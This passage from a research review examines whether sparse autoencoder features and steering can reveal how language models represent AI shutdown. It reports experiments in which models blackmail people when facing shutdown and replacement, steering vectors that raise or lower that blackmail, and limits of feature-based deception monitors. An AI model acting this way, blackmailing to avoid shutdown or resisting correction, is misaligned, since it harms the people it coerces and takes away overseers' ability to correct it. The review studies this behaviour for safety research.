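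That author's method would suit the study of shutdown well, though the author did not use it for that. One sentence in each pair could say that engineers will switch off the model reading it, and the other that they will switch off another company's model. A likely obstacle is that, in the original study, no strength of steering against the murder features brought murder close to zero without also causing many responses to break down. The author warns that if steering changes the model in other ways, the results would show what "this entirely different model" does, not what the original would have done.

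### Steering the scenario without SAEs

Researchers have also changed blackmail rates with vectors that don't come from an SAE. Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail. In *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models*, a vector derived from responses to Zen koans reduced blackmail by 46 percentage points when Gemma 3 27B faced shutdown and replacement, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by only 2.4 points. Removing the refusal direction raised the share of responses that affirmed self-preservation from 11.4 to 61.4 percent, but the koan vector appeared to reduce blackmail by a route separate from both refusal and self-preservation. A model can apparently blackmail less often without any change in how it represents its own survival, so a lower blackmail rate is not enough to show that a feature represents shutdown.

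## Whether feature labels and steering results can be trusted

Most of the evidence so far depends on the assumptions that a feature's label describes what the feature responds to and that clamping the feature changes only that. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on open-weight models, for which anyone can train an SAE. Neither holds reliably, but the failures weaken some conclusions much more than others.

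### Features that miss matching texts

A feature's label is based on passages that activate the feature, so it doesn't show how often the feature stays inactive on similar passages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and calculated the fraction of new passages that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

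The test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The closer analysis covered 1,347 features whose labels predicted their activity well. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages were not at fault, since people who compared 62 passages that failed to activate the feature with the originals judged 79 percent indistinguishable, against 83 percent for passages that did activate it.

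Ten passages per feature give only a rough estimate. A feature that is active on 80 percent of similar texts would score five or lower about 3 percent of the time, so some of the 82 features may be better than they look. It would score two or lower in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, so the 23 are almost certainly real failures.

Most well-labeled features therefore passed, but Tian and colleagues excluded rare features, those for which they found fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens. If passages about switching off an AI came up once in 100 million tokens, a feature for them would not have been tested. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider, and Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is more than 30 times as wide as this one. So if a deception feature is inactive throughout a transcript, that is weak evidence that the model was honest.

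### How a dictionary could lose the idea of AI shutdown

Two known problems could make a feature miss texts that fit its label. One is splitting, in which several narrower features replace a broad one, as with the San Francisco features in Anthropic's dictionaries. The other is absorption, in which the broad feature remains but becomes inactive wherever a narrower one applies. Tian and colleagues give the example of a math feature that is inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead.

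The training loss rewards absorption. Suppose a passage describes a crew disconnecting a ship's computer, and the model represents it as $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a direction for AI shutdown and $\mathbf{q}$ one for science fiction. Let both have length one and be at right angles. An SAE could rebuild the vector in two ways:

$$\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q} = 1\cdot\mathbf{p} + 1\cdot\mathbf{q} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

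Representing a passage with two features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. One combined feature gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If such passages are common enough, training will favor the combined feature, and the general shutdown feature will be inactive on them.

Now imagine 100 passages about switching off an AI system, with invented numbers.

| Passages | Number | Active feature |
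|---|---|---|
| Novels in which a crew disconnects a computer | 40 | Rebellious computers in fiction |
| Notices that a company will retire a chat model | 30 | Software reaching the end of its life |
| Essays on whether an AI would allow its shutdown | 20 | Arguments about AI safety |
| Everything else | 10 | AI shutdown |

The general feature has a sensitivity of 10 percent, meaning it fires on only a tenth of the relevant passages, and a smaller dictionary might not include it at all. A researcher reading the labels would find features for fiction, software and AI safety, and might conclude that the model has no concept of AI shutdown. Steering would not resolve the question either, because suppressing the software feature might change how the model responds to a retirement notice while leaving the concept intact in all other contexts.

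Looking for one feature with the right label is therefore risky. A safer approach is to train a simple classifier to distinguish varied passages about AI shutdown from matched passages about other things, using either many features at once or the model's raw activations. Neither version requires the concept to have its own feature.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features also appeared under other seeds. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to break down a model's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

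The problem may be milder for Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on active features were more stable than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token. Anthropic used the first design in 2024, and OpenAI used the second for GPT-4.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual features. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If that number is $X_i$, the estimated chance that feature $i$ reappears is

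$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how seldom they are active. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of labels for unstable features and 11 percent of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent for unstable features and 32 percent for stable ones. This is mildly encouraging for features about betrayal or dangerous AI, which concern meaning rather than spelling.

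Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activation space under every seed. Suppose one SAE has three features at right angles to each other, while another might have a feature pointing equally along all three. Its cosine with each of the three is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, below the threshold, so it counts as a new feature even though both SAEs cover the same three-dimensional space.

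Feature stability varies a lot with the SAE's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a very small model. The share of stable features was 64 percent with 64 active features per token, 56 percent with 128, and 3 percent with 256. The last figure is so low partly because most features in that SAE were hardly ever active.

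They also found that a classifier could use six statistics of a single SAE, such as how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbors, to rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 percent of the time. Anthropic could apply something similar to its existing SAEs without training new ones, although the method has so far been tried only on small models and one type of SAE.

Other researchers have tried to make SAEs more stable.

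| Remedy | Source | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Gerasimov and colleagues | Merge features from several seeds, drop near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from those most likely to reappear |
| Identifiable SAEs | Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* | Allow negative activations and change the architecture and training so that the solution is closer to unique |
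| Weight regularization | *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) | Add a constraint on the SAE's weights |

Pooling kept the reconstruction nearly as good as before. However, Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary can reconstruct equally well and still activate different features on the same text. For monitoring, this is a more serious problem than an unstable dictionary, because a monitor relies on which features are active.

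Anthropic does not appear to have published a check of whether its features for AI and power reappear when an SAE is trained with another seed. Its 1M and 34M dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet both have features for AI that escapes control, which is some indirect evidence that they would. If features change with the seed, that would cast doubt on any claim that depends on how many features a topic has, or on a topic having none. It would threaten steering results less, because if adding a certain vector makes Claude plan a lie, that remains true even if no other SAE finds the same vector.

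### What strong clamps do

Many of the clamps in the Claude experiments pushed a feature well beyond its normal range. Clamping a feature that strongly may change its effect rather than just exaggerate it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third task.

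These vectors show that steering harder along a direction doesn't always produce more of the same concept. Hewitt built them to behave this way, so they aren't evidence that ordinary SAE features do. But the unsafe-code feature in Claude Mythos Preview suggests that real features can have the same problem, since its effect reversed in some settings as steering strength changed. Publishing results at several strengths, including some within the normal range, would be a simple safeguard.

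In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic tested its own method by steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general-knowledge scores held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are in the same units as the clamps published earlier that year, the secrecy experiment was at the edge of that range, and the Golden Gate Bridge, scam email and racist abuse experiments were outside it.

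Even within the safe range, the effects often strayed from the labels.

| Feature, steered from −5 to 5 | Expected effect | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias rose by 10% | Age bias rose by 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers rose by only 3.9% | |

The first row also shows that we can't infer the direction of a feature's effect from its label. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased the bias, though it could plausibly have reduced it. Similarly, we can't assume that turning up a feature for warnings about dangerous AI would make a model either more careful or more dangerous.

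Anthropic used only ten samples per question, so some of the smaller effects may be noise. In a limited comparison, it found that writing instructions in the prompt had side effects similar in size to those of steering with features. People who hold one political opinion often hold certain others, and a model that learned from their writing may link those opinions whichever method is used to steer it. These side effects may therefore reflect real associations in the model more than a defect in SAEs.

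### Whether a clear label predicts useful steering

A researcher might hope to avoid these problems by choosing features with especially clear labels. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three small models and scored each SAE on how well labels predicted its features' activity and how well its features steered the model. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the clearer features steers better about 65 percent of the time:

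$$\frac{1 + 0.30}{2} = 0.65$$

They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. These features steered 52.5 percent better than those chosen by the best earlier method, but the link between clear labels and good steering disappeared among them.

The comparison supports choosing features by their effects, as OpenAI did when it found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, and then checking the labels separately. Most of the steering experiments on self-reports began by choosing features by label alone, which is the weaker method. However, because the comparison is between whole SAEs, it doesn't show that a feature's own label is useless for predicting its effect.

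### When steering damages the model

Steering can also change a model's behavior by impairing its reasoning. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests. They found one by recording which features were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then clamped that feature to activations of 10 and 12.

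| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Refusals of safe prompts | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

Steering was less successful than the refusals of unsafe prompts alone would suggest, because the stronger clamp also cut the model's mathematics score by more than half. Excessive refusal does not explain the drop, since the model never refused a benchmark question. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

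In the shutdown scenarios, clamping a feature could lower the blackmail rate by damaging the model's reasoning, without affecting any motive. To commit blackmail, the model has to notice the affair in the emails, connect it with the plan to replace the model, and write a threat. A general knowledge test under the same clamp would detect severe damage, but a better control would be an equally complicated task in the same mailbox, such as finding a double booking and writing to the people involved.

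Steering can also cause damage too narrow for a general test to detect. Goyal and Daumé say steering should preserve general abilities, behaviors closely related to the target, and those related behaviors under changed conditions. They note that researchers seldom check for damage to related behaviors. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering one safety behavior often changes others. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of social bias, steering of fine-tuned models mostly suppressed unrelated answers instead of the stereotyped ones, and the overall scores did not show this.

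### Models that correct steered answers

Models sometimes resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked models to explain everyday things while steering them with an unrelated feature. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while turning up a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

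Llama restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 percent of the 4,877 the new attempt was better. Four smaller models improved their answers this way less than 1 percent of the time. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

The researchers then found 26 features that distinguished answers matched to their questions from answers shuffled among the questions. Setting all 26 to zero cut the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, a reduction of about 25 percent. With nearly 4,900 trials in each condition, chance is an unlikely explanation ($z \approx 3.8$), and removing random features caused no such reduction. However, three quarters of the restarts remained, so most of what produces them must lie outside these features.

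A control experiment suggests that much of this comes from Llama responding to the off-topic text, rather than detecting that somebody has tampered with its activity. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer as if it had written it, the model corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time. This doesn't fully explain how well Llama stays on topic after a correction while the steering continues. An on-topic opening of the same length helped a steered model only about half as much as its own correction did.

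### Reading a null result

If researchers suppress a candidate shutdown feature and the blackmail rate stays the same, the feature may still play a part in the decision, because resistance and the other problems allow several other explanations for the result.

A concept may survive clamping because it is spread over several features and the unclamped ones are enough to sustain it. It may also survive in the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, because the usual clamping procedure adds that part back unchanged. A weak clamp may not remove enough, and a model that writes out its reasoning may recover partway through. Llama announced corrections too rarely for them to hide a large effect by themselves, but McKenzie and colleagues did not count unannounced corrections.

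Or the experiment may simply be too small. If suppression really lowered the blackmail rate from 40 to 30 percent, a comparison of 50 runs with and without the clamp would detect the drop at the usual standard of significance less than one time in five. An 80 percent chance would take about 350 runs per condition:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

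A null result is informative when the same clamp is shown to have some other effect. While suppressing the feature, researchers could ask the model what the company plans to do with it. If the model still answers that the company will replace it on Friday, the clamp has largely failed to suppress the idea, and we learn little from the unchanged blackmail rate. If the model can no longer answer, but still finds the double booking in the mailbox and still resorts to blackmail, then its replacement is probably not the reason for the blackmail.

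### Simple probes and random controls

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a particular concept from a model's activations. Peng and colleagues summarize two large comparisons of SAEs with other methods. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than probes trained on the raw activations, even when examples were scarce or mislabeled. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model better than SAE features did.

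The detection result makes sense because an SAE computes its features from the activations and cannot add information to them. But probes share the main weakness of contrastive vectors. For example, a shutdown probe trained on frightening stories and cheerful ones may detect fear instead of shutdown.

Random controls can test labels as well as steering. Heap and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automated labeling still produced plausible labels for many features. One likely reason is that even an untrained network receives different inputs for different words, so a feature could respond to "robot" without the network having any concept of robots. It is harder to explain this way a betrayal feature that is active on texts about companies, armies and lovers that share few words. Training an SAE on a randomized copy of the same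 model would show how readily such features appear without learning, but studies of safety features rarely include this control.

### The argument for single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether learned dictionaries are necessary. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. He estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7 percent or so have two related functions. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found that only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

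Cammarata thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions grew out of each other. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. He warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Labels based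 only on activating passages can therefore miss what a neuron does, as they can with SAE features.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds measurements from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent, and descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy which passages would activate them. The second test was easy because the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

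*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9 percent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A reader would therefore have more neurons to examine, even if each one were clear. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the findings carry over to their closed models.

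Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features: they are part of the model, so they don't change with an SAE's seed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap) found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. The residual stream, however, has no neurons of its own. And finding a neuron for AI shutdown, like finding a feature for it, would leave open whether the model applies the concept to itself.

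### What SAEs are still good for

The comparisons with probes and prompting all start with a concept someone has already named, so they don't test how well SAEs find unexpected ones. In one example from Peng and colleagues, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on headlines, and an SAE helped them identify surprise as a factor. They already understood the concept of surprise but hadn't known that it affected clicks.

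Several of the most interesting findings about Claude and GPT-4o came from examining features without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. Probably no one would have trained a probe for guilt to monitor a model emptying files, or one for fake smiles to study a model's answers about its own circumstances. OpenAI found the toxic persona by ranking features, without first assuming that a persona was responsible. Each label is best treated as a hypothesis that researchers can test with a probe or a contrastive vector built from new examples.

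Researchers studying shutdown already know the concept they are looking for, so a probe trained on matched examples is probably a better tool for finding it than an SAE. Anthropic's SAEs, for example, missed a model's awareness of graders, which contrastive vectors picked up. An SAE would be more useful for showing what else is active when a model reads that it will be replaced, such as suspicion of a test, loyalty to a user, or a concept nobody has thought to look for.
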